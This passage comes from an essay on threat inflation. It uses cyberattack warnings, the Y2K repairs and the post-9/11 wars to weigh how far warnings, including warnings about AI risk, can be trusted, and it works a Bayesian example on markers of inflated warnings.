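| **Clarke and Knake:** China has planted logic bombs in American infrastructure | Partly right: hackers gained access that they could use for sabotage |
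| **Clarke and Knake:** one attack could kill thousands and paralyse the country | Nothing close to it has happened in 16 years |
| **Brito and Watkins:** the public evidence for a catastrophe is weak | Right in 2011 |
| **Brito and Watkins:** Stuxnet is one data point | Right in 2011, but many more followed |
| **Brito and Watkins:** contractors and politicians gain from the fear | Right |
| **CITP:** the danger is real and growing, whoever profits from it | Right |

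Brito and Watkins judged the evidence well, and the doomsday scenario still looks inflated. But a power company that relaxed because of their article would have been unprepared for the attacks that began four years later. Brito and Watkins refuted the bad examples and circular argument that Clarke and Knake used to support their warning, but the warning itself was partly correct.

AI warnings could turn out like the warnings about cyberattacks, with serious but survivable incidents that confirm the general worry but not the worst forecast. The cyber record can't show that they will, because every attack so far was carried out by people who wanted something and could stop, which may not be true of a misaligned AI.

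### Why the list of inflated threats is biased

Scholars usually apply the label "threat inflation" after a danger has failed to appear, while warnings that come true are covered in books about intelligence failures. If American inspectors had found a nuclear programme in Iraq in 2003, Kaufmann would not have written his article, even if officials had argued just as badly. A list of dismissed warnings has the opposite bias, because people remember such warnings only if they come true.

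Knowing how an event turned out makes people think it was more predictable, as the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975. The tail numbers on Soviet bombers and the reports from the summer of 2001 now look like obvious clues, but analysts at the time had to pick them out from many others that led nowhere.

To learn what a marker proves, a researcher would need to know how often it appears in true warnings as well as inflated ones. Suppose that 10% of warnings are true and that a marker appears in 80% of inflated warnings and 50% of true ones. For simplicity, this treats every warning that isn't true as inflated, although some are honest false alarms. Out of 1,000 warnings:

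| | True | Inflated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows the marker | 50 | 720 | 770 |
| Doesn't show it | 50 | 180 | 230 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Of the 770 warnings that show the marker, 50 are true, so finding the marker lowers the chance that a warning is true only from 10% to about 6.5%. A scholar who studied just the 900 inflated warnings would find the marker in four out of five of them and might think it was strong evidence of inflation. Even if a warning showed four such markers, all independent of one another, it would still have about a 1.7% chance of being true.

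The result depends mostly on how common the marker is among true warnings. If it appeared in only 5% of them, finding it would lower the chance that a warning is true to 0.7%. Nobody has measured this figure for any of Kaufmann's markers, and it can't be estimated from five well-known cases. A proper study would collect warnings from a given period, have people score each one without knowing the outcome, and then check which came true.

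Until someone does this, a marker alone is a poor reason to reject a claim. The remaining doubt also matters more for some dangers than for others. A 6.5% chance that a film is good may not justify buying a ticket, but few people would board a plane with a 6.5% chance of crashing.

### When prevention looks like a false alarm

A warning can also look false because people acted on it. Before 1 January 2000, governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars finding and fixing the millennium bug. Little went wrong that night, and many people concluded that the warnings had been a hoax.

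Some of the Y2K faults that programmers missed did cause harm. At a hospital in Sheffield, England, a computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and so gave more than 150 of them the wrong risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. But such cases don't show that all the spending on repairs was necessary. Countries such as Italy and Russia prepared much less and also had few problems, which suggests that others overspent. The comparison is imperfect, because those countries depended less on old computer systems and could use repairs that others had already developed.

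Successful prevention is easier to recognise when it leaves evidence. The Polish heating plant has a record of the destructive program its software blocked, which shows that there was an attack. Programmers who tested systems before 2000 could similarly list the failures they found. An advocate who can point only to the absence of disaster has much weaker evidence, because a useless precaution would have produced the same result.

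The same problem will arise if AI companies slow down and no catastrophe follows. Critics will say the danger was imaginary, while advocates will credit the slowdown. To help settle the argument, companies could record now what they expect to happen without new safeguards, and later publish the dangerous behaviour that testers caught.

### Comparing the costs of the two errors

Advocates often argue that people should prefer a false alarm to a missed warning when the danger is irreversible. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 5% chance that a dam will burst this month and needs a month to inspect it. If the 1,000 people below it leave and the dam is sound, they lose a month at home. If they stay, the expected death toll is 50. Leaving is better, because they can move back and will know within a month whether they needed to leave.

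The argument is much weaker if nobody can inspect the dam, because the residents would then have to abandon the town for good and both choices could cause a permanent loss. A temporary AI slowdown is therefore easier to defend on these grounds if researchers use the time to learn something that could allow the slowdown to end, while a permanent ban needs a stronger case.

False alarms and overreactions to true ones can also do irreversible harm. *Examining Changing American Perceptions of the Terrorist Threat* (Persons, 2017) reports that by February 2013 more than 6,600 American service members had died in Afghanistan and Iraq, more than twice the number of people killed on September 11, and that one estimate put the eventual cost of the two wars above $4 trillion. These figures leave out the far larger number of Afghans and Iraqis who died. After missing one true warning, American leaders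 became too ready to believe others. Mueller recalls in *Is There Still a Terrorist Threat?* that in 2003 a group of 200 officials and executives thought an attack worse than September 11 was likely before the end of 2004.

Irreversibility does not justify Cheney's 1% rule either. It is a good reason to act on a lower probability than usual, but not on just any probability, however low.

False alarms make people slower to believe the next warning. In 2022, the memory of false claims about Iraq's weapons made people slower to believe American warnings that Russia would invade Ukraine. American officials partly overcame that distrust by releasing unusually specific intelligence about Russia's plans, including troop numbers that outsiders could compare with satellite photographs.
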